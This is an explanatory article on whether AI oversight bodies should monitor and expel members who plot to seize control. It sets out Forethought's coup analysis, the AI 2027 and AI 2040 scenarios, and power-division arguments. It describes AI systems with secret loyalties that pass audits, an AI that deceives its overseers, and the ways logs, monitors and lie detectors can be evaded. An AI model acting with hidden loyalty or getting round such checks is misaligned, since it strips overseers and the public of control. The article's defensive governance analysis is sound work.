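# Surveillance of AI oversight bodies as a safeguard against capture

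## Who oversees powerful AI, and how such a body can be captured

Surveillance of AI oversight bodies is a proposed safeguard against takeover of the groups that control powerful artificial intelligence. An oversight body is a board, committee, regulator or council with authority over how people build or use such AI. It may have only a few members, and the AI they oversee may one day give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else. Under the proposal, the body would watch its own members and remove any who plot to take control for themselves.

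Some critics of this surveillance would rather divide power among several groups, so that no single one is worth taking over. Others fear that whoever runs the surveillance could use it to expel rivals. No AI oversight body has yet policed its members this way, so most of the evidence comes from governments, central banks and auditing.

### Capture from outside and from within

Suppose that seven people control one AI system, which carries out any instruction a majority of them approves. The seven are overseers, and their committee is the oversight body. Its governing coalition is the people (or, in an international body, the states) whose joint agreement decides what the body does. In this example, any four members who vote together form one. There are 35 possible groups of four, so in ordinary times the coalition shifts from one question to the next.

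An oversight body is captured when it comes to serve a narrow group, whether outsiders or some of its own members. If four of the seven members form a permanent bloc and use the AI for their own ends, they have captured the committee, even if every vote follows the rules. A conspiracy is a secret agreement among some overseers, or between an overseer and others, to take control by illegitimate means. Capture can happen without a conspiracy, and many conspiracies fail.

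Economists mostly use "capture" to describe when a regulated industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and have it run chiefly for their own benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake will usually organize better than a large public in which each person loses a little. Stigler's account doesn't require a conspiracy. Firms lobby, supply technical information that officials lack and hire former officials, and they do much of this openly.

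In 2026 there was an open contest over who would write the rules for AI. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raised the prospect that the industry and the administration would converge on a regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision. In September a coalition of advocacy groups, in a letter published by ARI (2026), urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. A month later *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already under discussion in Congress and argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. At least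 one company that the regulator would oversee has thus tried to draft the law, although lobbying over a bill is ordinary politics and no such regulator yet exists to be captured.

In a seizure by insiders, by contrast, one or more overseers take the body's power for themselves. They need secrecy because their colleagues, who are among the victims, could stop them. Surveillance of individual overseers is aimed mainly at this danger. A monitor (the person, office or AI system that watches the overseers and reports on them) might search for secret deals and find none at a regulator whose staff have come to share the industry's outlook. One person can also pose both dangers. A company executive who sits on an oversight committee with government officials is both an overseer and a member of the regulated industry.

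### Why AI raises the stakes

Seizing power has usually required many people's cooperation. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs officers to pass on the orders, soldiers to carry them out and civil servants to keep the ministries running afterwards, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe how heads of state have likewise had to rely on a "ruling coalition" of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, and company leaders on boards and senior executives.

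The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose that each person approached has a one-in-twenty chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others. A plot that needs fifty recruits then has about an 8 percent chance of staying secret. One member of the seven-member committee needs only three recruits for a majority, and that plot has about an 86 percent chance of staying secret. These figures are only illustrative, because real plotters choose sympathetic people and real informers influence one another. But numbers protect a small committee less than they protect an army, even before AI is considered.

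Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could reduce the number of people a coup leader must recruit to nearly zero. They mean AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack.

One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A leader has to earn the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who have consciences and careers of their own, but AI systems that replace them could simply obey. The loyalty need not be hidden, because a head of state can point out that the commander-in-chief is entitled to command the military's machines. In one of the paper's illustrations, officials rush robot soldiers into service during a standoff with a rival power. The developers have trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has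 settled which comes first, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. The paper does not predict slavish loyalty by default, since the military and government would face pressure to make their systems law-abiding. It warns, however, that leaders have real authority to push the other way, and that it is hard to write down in advance what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what the law is.

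Another is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into an AI system to serve a particular person or group. The paper treats the head of an AI company as the most likely culprit. In its scenario, the chief executive replaces human engineers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, which eventually run military equipment. Inspecting the equipment when the army buys it may be too late, because the AI that helped design it was already disloyal and could have worked hard to make it pass.

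When Forethought published this argument in April 2025, it was largely a forecast, and Forethought noted that known deceptive systems were crude and easy to expose. Newer evidence supports the argument somewhat more. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) presents the first test models with narrow secret loyalties, which researchers built to see whether auditors would notice. As the title indicates, the loyalties went undetected in black-box audits, in which examiners can question a model but cannot look inside it. A narrow loyalty covers a limited range of circumstances, so these models fall well short of the general hidden allegiance that a coup would need. Still, they make it harder to assume that a routine inspection would catch such an allegiance.

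The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. AI companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, and may never release those that are best at hacking or weapons design. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use of such a model, citing productivity, and a head of state could do so citing national security. As AI takes over the research, fewer employees need access, and fewer people know what the best system can do. Exclusive access also makes the other dangers worse. For example, someone with sole use of a model that excels at AI research could build secret loyalties into AI systems that nobody else has the tools to find.

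If the AI is already secretly loyal to an ambitious member of the seven-member committee, the committee's votes may no longer matter. That member doesn't have to win over three colleagues, because the AI will serve that member however the committee votes, even if the vote is unanimous.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of such a body. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it races a Chinese rival to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the company's most advanced system, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of government representatives and company leaders. The story has two endings, which depend on one committee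 vote. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the "slowdown" ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humans stay in charge.

The rest of the slowdown ending is about which humans control the AI. The President merges the trailing American companies' efforts into OpenBrain, and the committee ends up with five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must now approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets the AI's goals and rules. The AI gives the committee's formal orders priority over those of individual project leaders, and it is instructed not to help anyone make unapproved changes to the goals of future AIs.

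The paper does not specify whether sign-off from the full committee means unanimity or a vote of the whole body. A single honest member could block a corrupt change to the Spec if approval had to be unanimous, but eleven members out of twenty could push one through under majority rule.

The committee also adopts a simple form of surveillance, in which every member, along with staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of everyone's dealings with the models, except those of ordinary consumers. This is meant to stop any member from getting superintelligent help in plotting against the others, and in the story it has some effect. As the 2028 election approaches, members back different candidates, but none of them can secretly ask the AI for campaign advice. They end up giving both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because somebody might go public. The logs do little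 to restrain the committee as a whole. Its members wonder whether there should be safeguards against their own appetite for power, but mostly avoid the question.

Kokotajlo and colleagues state twice that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, and in an appendix on who rules the future they argue that the arrangement cannot last. Sooner or later, they write, the committee must either give up its power or use its AI to subvert democracy, possibly after purging some of its own members. They find both outcomes plausible. Members who object to a takeover could alert Congress, and a divided committee could not turn the AI wholly to one side's purposes. But some members might fear what superintelligent investigators would find in their past if power spread more widely, and the AI might offer them a way to keep control with almost no risk or bloodshed. The AI Futures Project, the group behind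 the scenario, later called this concentration of power a "less-than-desirable" part of the ending.

That remark comes from a companion story in which the committee fails completely. OpenBrain's chief executive has private use of an AI that refuses nothing and keeps no log of their conversations. He orders it to corrupt the training of the company's other models, and gets it the access it needs by telling a few compliant employees that he is investigating insider threats. By the time the government creates the Oversight Committee, Agent-4 already serves him. Other members consider seizing power, and Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Later, rival executives insist on auditing its successor for hidden loyalties, and the tests detect none.

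Assuming AI itself does not take over, the group's members guess that there is a 2 to 20 percent chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. The story also depends on developers being good at giving an AI the goals they intend but bad at checking what goals it has, and the writers acknowledge a tension between the two. Both scenarios provide an unusually specific design, with a membership, a voting procedure and a logging rule that readers can test for weak points, but neither is evidence of how a real committee would behave.

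### Bodies that exist or are under discussion

At the end of 2026 no known body has the powers of that fictional committee. Several have, or would have, a part of them.

Inside the companies, boards and the bodies that choose them hold authority. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Each company has its own rules for removing directors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) proposes two additional bodies at each leading developer, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, to supervise AI that the company uses in-house. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

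The United States has no law establishing an equivalent regulator, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast a developer's AI becomes more capable. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

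Other proposals would concentrate more authority in one place. The AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, would have an international consortium manage the pace of development and would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a single project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, have specialized internal auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage risk, and a response plan for an internal power grab.

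Some of these bodies would be more valuable to a plotter than others. Someone who captured the Commerce Department regulator could approve a dangerous model or hold back a competitor's, but could not give the models orders. A company board or the leadership of a centralized project is much more like the seven-member committee, because it can direct the AI itself.

### Ways of watching overseers

The mildest form of surveillance is to record official acts: votes, minutes, signed orders and formal meetings. These records can expose an overseer who misuses the powers of the office, and they let outsiders work out afterwards who approved what. But they reveal little about intentions. If the same four members of a seven-member body vote together all year, the minutes alone don't show whether they are conspiring or simply agree.

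Logging AI use means keeping the instructions that overseers give to AI systems and the answers they receive. It fits the three risk factors closely, since a plotter who relies on AI in place of human allies has to communicate with the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues' fictional committee opens its logs to every member. The oversight bodies that Stix and colleagues propose would enforce rules on internal use through technical monitoring and human review. Logging fails if someone uses a model that nobody logs, which is how the chief executive in the AI Futures Project's story got started. The logs of a heavily used system would also be far too long for people to read, so members would rely on AI assistants, and an assistant with the same secret loyalty could leave out the parts that matter.

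A monitor could also examine overseers' finances and contacts, including their bank accounts, gifts, outside employment, travel, and the people they meet or call. This form of surveillance is the best suited to detecting bribery or recruitment by outsiders, and therefore the most useful against capture by industry. It also intrudes the most on people outside the committee, such as overseers' family and friends, and gives the monitor a lot of compromising information.

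Honesty testing covers any method of judging whether a person is lying, from the polygraph to AI-based lie detection. Applied to the seven-member committee, it would mean asking each member whether they have made a secret agreement to take control. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider using lie detectors on government officials so that the United States and China can check that neither is breaking a treaty. They think that present-day detectors work badly, that advanced AI may fix this, and that politicians will resist because they want to keep the ability to lie. In their story, China would not trust a detector built by American AI, and one built by Chinese AI might be sabotaged to show truthful Americans as lying. A committee could face a similar problem if the only AI good enough to test the overseers were the one they control. An unreliable test could also flag loyal overseers as conspirators.

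### Routes of removal

Surveillance protects an oversight body only if somebody can act on the findings. One way to act is to remove an overseer by ending their membership or powers. Fellow overseers may vote a member out, which can be quick, but the result depends on how many votes are required and whether the accused may take part. The authority that appointed the overseer, such as a president, board or trust, may dismiss them. A court may also order the removal after hearing evidence, though this is usually slower. If an overseer refuses to leave, the last resort is force, either through a lawful arrest or by a rival faction.

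People can also keep their titles but lose what made them powerful. The AI Futures Project cites the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose nuclear proliferation. On the seven-member committee, canceling a member's access to the AI and its logs could have much the same effect as expulsion. That member would still have a vote, but would have to rely on the other six for any account of what the AI was doing.

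## The case for watching overseers and removing those who conspire

The case for surveillance rests on finding plots early. While a plot is still only a plan and a few messages, the other overseers can end it with an ordinary vote to cut off their colleague's access to the AI. Once the AI obeys the plotter, they may no longer be able to revoke that access.

Several writers have supplied parts of the case, but none of them proposes the full sequence of watching overseers, investigating suspects and expelling conspirators. Forethought argues that AI developers should monitor how people, including the chief executive, use the most capable systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a hypothetical world with reliable lie detectors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the science fiction writer David Brin have written about the surveillance of whole societies.

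### From a secret plan to an early removal

A member who wants to take over the seven-member committee must keep the plan secret while sounding out possible allies, learning how the AI's safeguards work, obtaining permissions and perhaps changing how developers train the next model. Each of these tasks leaves evidence that someone else could find.

A plotter who replaces human helpers with AI has fewer people who could expose the plot, but the AI system can record every instruction. Logging could therefore partly make up for the loss of human witnesses.

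Even a reviewer who misses most traces may catch a plot that leaves several. Suppose a plot takes five steps and the reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing each one. If the chances are independent, the plot has about a 17 percent chance of staying hidden, and a ten-step plot has about a 3 percent chance. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because someone who finds one unlogged route to the AI can use it for every step.

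Colleagues may also become more willing to report a plot. If a plotter approached three members and each had a one in twenty chance of exposing the plot, it would stay secret about 86 percent of the time. A safe way to report that raised each member's chance to one in three would cut that to about 30 percent. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a backup in case other forms of transparency fail.

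A committee can stop a plotter more easily at the start, when that person has one vote and no private control over the AI. The other six members can then suspend the plotter's access in an afternoon. Mistakes also do less harm at this stage, because the committee can restore a loyal member's access once it has cleared up the matter. If it waits until the plotter has allies and a model secretly loyal to the plotter, it may need force, which may fail.

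The argument's last step is that people who expect to be caught will not conspire. Suppose a plotter gains G from success, loses L if caught, and has a probability p of being caught. A plotter who weighs expected gains against expected losses will go ahead if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so surveillance deters the plot only if p is greater than G/(G + L). That threshold is 50 percent when the gain equals the loss, and about 91 percent when the gain is ten times the loss.

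Deterrence is difficult here, because control of superintelligence would be an enormous prize and a plotter who is expelled may lose only a seat. The rest of the case doesn't depend on deterrence, since a monitor can still stop someone who was not deterred. Forethought also suggests that leaders may think seriously about seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards that remove the opportunity might keep them from considering it.

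### Why members might agree to be watched

Overseers would be voting to put themselves under surveillance, and powerful people don't usually volunteer for that. Forethought answers with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Behind the veil, even the most powerful leaders have good reason to want strong protections against a coup, because any of them could end up on the losing side.

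A hypothetical example shows when this works. Suppose each of the seven members values shared control at 1 and losing everything at 0. Each values sole control at 3 rather than 7, because one person can only enjoy so much power. If all seven are equally likely to win an open contest, it is worth 3/7, or about 0.43, to each of them. Since this is less than 1, they should all prefer shared control and the monitoring that protects it.

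A member who expects to win more than one time in three should prefer the contest. An unusually ambitious member who values sole control at 10 should prefer it even at equal odds. The argument is therefore more persuasive to cautious members than to those most worth watching. But on a committee that decides by majority, the cautious members can adopt the rules without the others' consent.

Watching overseers and removing those who conspire needs to start early. Forethought wants its safeguards in place by the time AI can give meaningful help with a coup, and hopes that a broad consensus formed now would let powerful people keep one another in check. In the AI Futures Project's earlier story, the chief executive knows who would lose from an honest audit, and he already controls the AI by the time the government creates a committee.

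It also helps if the rules cover everyone, because monitoring can then start without an accusation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of *AI 2040*, describes how the agreement between the United States and China in that scenario does this. Each country assumes that the other will cheat if it can, and sends auditors to the other's data centers. The deal is supposed to benefit both sides even on that assumption. Seven colleagues could log one another's AI use on the same basis, without first deciding whom they distrust.

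### Monitoring the use of AI

Forethought offers the most concrete measures. They apply to AI systems and the people who use them, and do not require tracking overseers outside work or inspecting their bank records.

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, and Forethought wants that training to cover requests for help with coups. But much of what a plotter needs looks ordinary. Lobbying is legal, and anyone repairing or exploiting a security flaw has to find it first. Some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, so developers should keep logs and review them later for patterns, alongside information about each user's role and duties. A request to map the weaknesses of a military network might be routine from a security engineer but alarming from a chief executive.

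This problem is especially awkward in AI research, because someone who asks an AI to build a model with a secret loyalty may be planning a coup or may be testing whether auditors can find one. Forethought describes two ways to handle such requests. The AI could do the work by default, with a reviewer later checking the log against the person's official duties, or it could refuse until several people had approved the request. Later review interferes less with research, but reviewers may discover a plot only after the damage is done. Prior approval therefore looks safer for a committee whose AI could give one member a decisive advantage. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more approvals and closer review, because they are more likely to produce loyalties that nobody else can detect.

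The security measures have to hold against the people in charge, because a senior executive can demand permissions that a spy would have to steal. Forethought suggests that developers either avoid training models without safeguards or allow access to them only through an interface that records all use, or with the permission of several people. Separate human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and more than one person would review all the code. Developers would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code computed from its internal numbers, and store copies in several safe places. If anybody altered the model, the fingerprint would no longer match.

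However, researchers routinely train models further, and any such training could produce a version that ignores its rules. Forethought acknowledges this gap and calls for more research on it. It also recommends a realistic final test in which a designated team tries to get hold of a model without safeguards and to plant a secret loyalty.

The AI itself could raise the alarm. Forethought proposes that developers configure AI systems to alert independent parties whenever someone asks for help with a coup, which it calls "AI whistleblowing". An alert that goes only to the committee's chair is useless if the chair is the plotter. Forethought wants sensitive information in general to be available to a significant number of the project's employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes. A plotter would struggle to silence all of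 them. An AI secretly loyal to the plotter would send no alert, so the committee would still need logs kept by a separate system and auditors who can examine the AI's internals.

Using the weapons that a plotter would eventually need could also require several people's approval. In one of Forethought's designs, a large group of autonomous weapons would act only on orders approved this way. Larger changes to the group's objective would require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

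Forethought considers training AI systems to interpret ambiguous rules by predicting how an appointed committee would interpret them, but warns that complete deference would allow the committee to stage a coup. Soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that announced it now held legislative and executive power, whereas an AI trained to accept the committee's every interpretation would obey a similar announcement from the committee. Forethought thinks it more promising to have the AI predict what the members would say if they were in their right minds and acting in good faith, but admits that this is harder to define. Logs that only the seven members can read protect the members from one another but do not protect the public if all seven conspire, which is a reason to send copies elsewhere.

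A determined leader could also dismantle many of these measures on the way to power. Forethought concedes this, but expects the measures to be harder to remove if they are already established, are well justified and reduce productivity only slightly. A company's chief executive can't cancel government oversight alone.

### Lie detection in *AI 2040*

Logs record what people do with AI, but not what two overseers agree to on a walk in the woods. A working lie detector could reveal such an agreement. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction, gives such detectors a role in keeping peace between states.

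The scenario responds to a danger much like the one facing the seven-member committee. The AI Futures Project argues that even if companies make superintelligence follow their wishes, a tiny group or a single person will control "the world's only army of superintelligences" for some months. It expects the AIs to present these people with options, some of which amount to taking over the world. The plan's main remedies are an international deal, public research and many competing companies, with lie detection as an additional safeguard.

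Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a review that largely endorses the plan, describes how reliable lie detection for AIs and humans would keep politicians and chief executives, among others, honest. In the scenario, detectors for AIs become reliable in 2037. Once human lie detection works well, international agreements become more stable than ever, because a leader who plans to cheat needs an excuse for refusing to prove their honesty.

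Refusing the test becomes suspicious because honest people have little reason to refuse. Suppose that one overseer in a hundred is plotting, that plotters always refuse a perfectly accurate test, and that one honest overseer in ten also refuses, perhaps to protect their privacy. Someone who refuses then has about a 9 percent chance of being a plotter. If only one honest overseer in a hundred refuses, the chance rises to about 50 percent. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence of plotting as the test becomes normal and fewer honest people refuse it. At first, refusals might be weak evidence, since many politicians would refuse for reasons unrelated to a coup.

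The test would also have to ask the right questions. Bayesian Investor worries that some AIs will pass because they mistakenly believe they share human goals. Similarly, a human overseer who thinks an emergency justifies a private pact may sincerely deny being part of a conspiracy. Questions about specific acts, such as whether the overseer has asked an AI to conceal anything from the other overseers, would leave less room for self-deception.

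Apart from the question of their accuracy, these tests may not be ready when they are needed. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China strike their deal in 2029. If human lie detection matured only when the AI version did, the agreement would have to survive eight years without it. Bayesian Investor notes that AI would be weak at enforcing the deal at the start, and gives roughly a 70 percent chance that the hoped-for lie detection arrives in time. A committee that took control of powerful AI in 2030 would have to rely on other forms of monitoring first.

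One of the scenario's writers at the AI Futures Project said in a discussion with readers that widespread open-source lie detectors and privacy-preserving monitoring could help leave the world better prepared to build superintelligence. Making the detectors open source would partly address the objection that whoever builds them can rig them, because rival governments, or rival members of a committee, could inspect the same code.

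By 2040 the scenario relies less on judging people's intentions. According to Astral Codex Ten, humans still make policy, but AIs that researchers have confirmed to be trustworthy hold final control over dangerous powers such as nuclear weapons. If someone attempts a coup and orders a launch, the AI refuses, so the plotter might stay in office and still be unable to carry out the plot. This would make expulsion less urgent, but only after researchers had learned to verify an AI's loyalties. A present-day committee is so vulnerable because they cannot yet do this.

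### Bostrom's panopticon and Brin's two cities

Bostrom makes the most general argument for catching people before they act. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would happen if an invention let almost anyone destroy a city. Among billions of people, a few would want to do it. Punishing them afterward would not bring the city back, so society might survive only if it could reliably stop them in advance.

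Bostrom's illustration is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI sorts through the recordings, and human officers look at anything suspicious. An officer can speak to the wearer or send help to the scene. AI systems and other people watch the officers for abuses. He presents this as an extreme possibility that such a world might need, and does not recommend that governments start building it now.

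Bostrom's argument rests on the danger of catastrophes that leave no second chance, and an AI takeover may also leave its victims none. His panopticon covers entire populations, most of whom have no unusual power and never chose to be watched. An oversight body could limit surveillance to a handful of people who had accepted it as a condition of office, which makes it far easier to justify to them. But overseers, unlike ordinary citizens, may have the authority to appoint, pay or dismiss the people watching them. For dangers that come from powerful states, Bostrom looks mainly to stronger global governance instead of surveillance tags.

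Bostrom warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a government builds a surveillance system for emergencies and someone later uses it to rule as a tyrant. One precaution he suggests is to require permission from several independent parties before the system operates, and to give each decision-maker only the information they need. For the seven-member committee, this could mean that a reviewer sees a suspicious request without the member's name until two outside bodies agree to reveal it.

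Brin believes that cameras will spread whatever the law says, and that what matters is who can look through them. *The Transparent Society* (1998) compares two cities full of cameras. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any public camera and can also check on officers inside police headquarters, including those in the camera control room. Street crime is low in both cities, but people can hold the police to account only in the second.

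Brin concludes that ordinary people should watch the powerful in return, and doubts that privacy laws can stop the powerful from watching for long. His argument supports surveillance of overseers more directly than Bostrom's does, because he wants the public to watch the people at the top. It also weighs against a secret monitor who reports to one person. Members of the fictional committee in *AI 2027* can all read one another's logs, which follows Brin's principle within the committee, but the public can't read them. Full public access would be reckless where the logs contain weapons designs or methods of attack. In such cases, Forethought would give the information to several trusted groups, publish redacted versions where possible, and let independent auditors check that the redactions are justified.

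### One case on the seven-member committee

Suppose the seven members adopted these rules before any of them had a reason to object. A separate system logs all use of the AI and sends copies of the logs to a legislative committee and a safety institute. Three people must approve any work on hidden loyalties. One member, a company executive, then asks the AI to prepare training data that would make the next model put the executive's instructions ahead of the committee's. The executive describes this as a test of the auditors.

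The AI finds no approvals and declines. The request goes into the log, and because it could help with a takeover, an alert goes simultaneously to the other six members and both outside bodies. So far the case follows Forethought's measures closely. A reviewer checks the executive's duties and finds no role in auditing. Earlier logs contain questions, each innocent enough by itself, about which members might support a change to the voting rules.

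The committee now needs an inquiry, which goes beyond what Forethought proposes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* comes closest, with a response plan for an internal power grab. Under such a plan, the committee could suspend the executive's access, preserve the logs and compare the current model's fingerprint with the stored copies. Investigators would ask the head of auditing whether anyone had commissioned the test. If so, the executive broke the approval rule but probably wasn't plotting, and the committee could restore access. If nobody had commissioned it, they would question the executive and any member the executive had approached.

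Suppose the evidence points to a plot by the executive. The executive may answer it but may not vote on removal, which takes four of the other six members' votes. With no allies, the executive loses 6–0, and with two, still loses 4–2. With three, the vote is tied at 3–3 and the executive stays. Three allies also give the executive a majority of the full committee, so the members lose the power to expel a plotter at the moment the plotters gain control of the committee. The members can therefore act on an alert only if it arrives before the executive recruits a third ally.

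## The case for dividing power instead of watching people

Four votes on the seven-member committee are enough to control the AI. Advocates of dividing power want to limit what those four votes can do, for example by requiring a second body to also approve every change to the AI's instructions. A plotter who assembled a majority on the committee would then still not control the AI. On this view, an oversight body is safe when no small group can gain enough by plotting, whatever its members intend.

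Dividing power also makes plots easier to deter, because a smaller chance of getting caught will put off a plotter who has less to gain. If a plotter stands to gain ten times what they would lose if caught, a monitor needs to catch 91 percent of plots to deter them. If dividing power reduces the gain to a quarter of the loss, the monitor needs to catch only 20 percent, and nobody has to work out which members are ambitious.

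### Madison's rival offices

The classic version of the argument comes from the campaign to ratify the US Constitution. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison argued that written limits alone would not stop each branch of government from absorbing the powers of the others. He proposed giving the people who run each branch the legal means to resist the others and a personal reason to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, so that rival interests can make up for "the defect of better motives." A senator who wants to be important, for example, will defend the powers of the Senate, and the public benefits even if the senator cares little about it.

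This works only if the branches are really separate. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and no control over their pay. He made an exception for judges, partly because they need special qualifications and partly because judges with permanent posts soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. Long fixed terms might do the same for AI overseers, but they would also make a corrupt one harder to remove.

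Madison also considered protecting the weak through an authority above all factions, such as a hereditary ruler. He thought this protection precarious because such a ruler might side with the oppressors or turn on everyone. A powerful monitor set over an oversight body raises the same concern. Madison put more trust in a large society, whose many competing interests would make an unjust majority hard to assemble, and in the division between federal and state governments, which he called a "double security."

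His branches had different voters and different work. Two AI committees that drew their members from the same few companies and ministries would not become rivals just because they were formally separate under a charter.

### What a second committee adds

Suppose a plotter has a 20 percent chance of corrupting each of the seven members, independently of the others. The chance of corrupting exactly four is 35 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8³, or about 2.9 percent. Adding the chances for five, six and seven brings the chance of a corrupt majority to about 3.3 percent.

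A second seven-member committee with the same odds could be added, with any change to the AI's instructions requiring approval from both. If the two are independent, the chance that both have corrupt majorities is 3.3 percent of 3.3 percent, or about 0.1 percent. The 20 percent figure is invented, but the second committee would help a great deal under most plausible values.

The result depends heavily on the committees' independence, so Madison's worry about appointments is relevant here. Suppose one official appoints both committees, and there is a 5 percent chance that this official is a plotter who fills them with allies. The chance that both are corrupt rises to about 5.1 percent. A single committee chosen by the same official would have about an 8.2 percent chance of being corrupt, so the second one still helps. But adding more committees appointed by that official could never bring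 the figure below 5 percent.

The committees might also rely on the same AI system to summarize proposals, check code and search logs. If there is a 2 percent chance that this system has a secret loyalty and would deceive both committees, the overall risk is about 2.1 percent, roughly nineteen times the figure for two independent committees. Even if all fourteen members were honest, they could still approve what whoever secretly controlled the AI wanted.

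Independence can fail even if nobody rigs anything. Suppose a plotter has a 5 percent chance of winning over each member in calm times and a 35 percent chance in a crisis, with calm and crisis equally likely. The average is still 20 percent, but the chance that both committees are corrupt is now about 2 percent, because a crisis makes the members of both easier to win over at the same time.

### Spreading control over AI

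Forethought's 2025 report on coups applies this thinking to AI development. It recommends monitoring senior insiders, but also giving more people the power to say no. A company would have a strong, independent board, and its employees would keep some influence over development even after AI could replace them. Contracts between companies and governments would let each side veto especially dangerous projects or uses. Forethought considers these contracts particularly promising because they are fairly easy to introduce and would address a large part of the danger.

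Countries could hold vetoes too. Forethought's model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. That agreement lapsed in January 1948, so a formal veto may not outlast the circumstances that produced it.

Forethought would separately share access to AI, in a different way for each kind of ability. A model that can design weapons should not be widely available, but several government bodies should oversee its use. Tools for breaking into computers should go first to the people who defend critical systems. Employees and auditors should both have the best models for AI research, so that nobody can build a secret loyalty that the others lack the skill to find. Forethought would make strategic advice as widely available as possible. If publishing it is too risky, Forethought would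 still give it to all political parties and to foreign governments.

Forethought most wants to avoid a situation where a single actor has a dangerous ability and nobody else does. For the seven-member committee, this suggests giving all the members the same model. It also suggests giving them similar computing power, because a member who could run far more copies of the model, or run it for much longer, would still have an advantage.

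Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one supplier's disloyal systems would be too few to carry out a coup. But if all the suppliers design their products with AI from one developer, that developer could corrupt every product, so Forethought also wants the AI that suppliers use to come from several developers. The same reasoning applies to the two committees and their shared AI.

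However, a plotter may not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If one supplier's robots seized a capital while the rest waited for orders, dividing the army would have achieved little. The people who command the other parts need a reason to resist and the authority to do it quickly.

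Dividing power has a strong advantage over internal rules when someone tries to dismantle safeguards. Forethought argues that a measure is harder to remove if removing it would hurt other powerful actors, because they can fight back. A chief executive who quietly switches off a logging system may inconvenience no one. To cancel a government's veto, the same executive would have to take power from people who already have it and probably want to keep it, though they could still be bought off.

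### One project or several

Proposals to merge the leading AI companies into one national or Western project conflict with this approach. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, assesses whether a merger would do more good than harm. A merger would eliminate competing projects, whose staff have both the skill to recognize a rival's misconduct and a motive to expose it. It would probably also tie the remaining project more closely to the government, because a president with limited time can supervise one project more closely than five.

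A merged project could adopt safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and accepting limits on political lobbying. Davidson and Hadshar reply that the project's leaders could reverse these policies, while a company with real competitors has to keep offering good products to survive. They have not seen a good plan for preventing a single project from ignoring its checks once it had become enormously powerful.

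There are serious arguments for merging AI projects. Rival companies may neglect safety in order to win, and a single project could spend more on protecting its models from theft, although it would also be a more attractive target. Davidson and Hadshar call the overall balance very unclear and lean only tentatively against a merger. Their case is weaker if AI begins to speed up its own development, because a small lead could then grow until the other projects could no longer compete.

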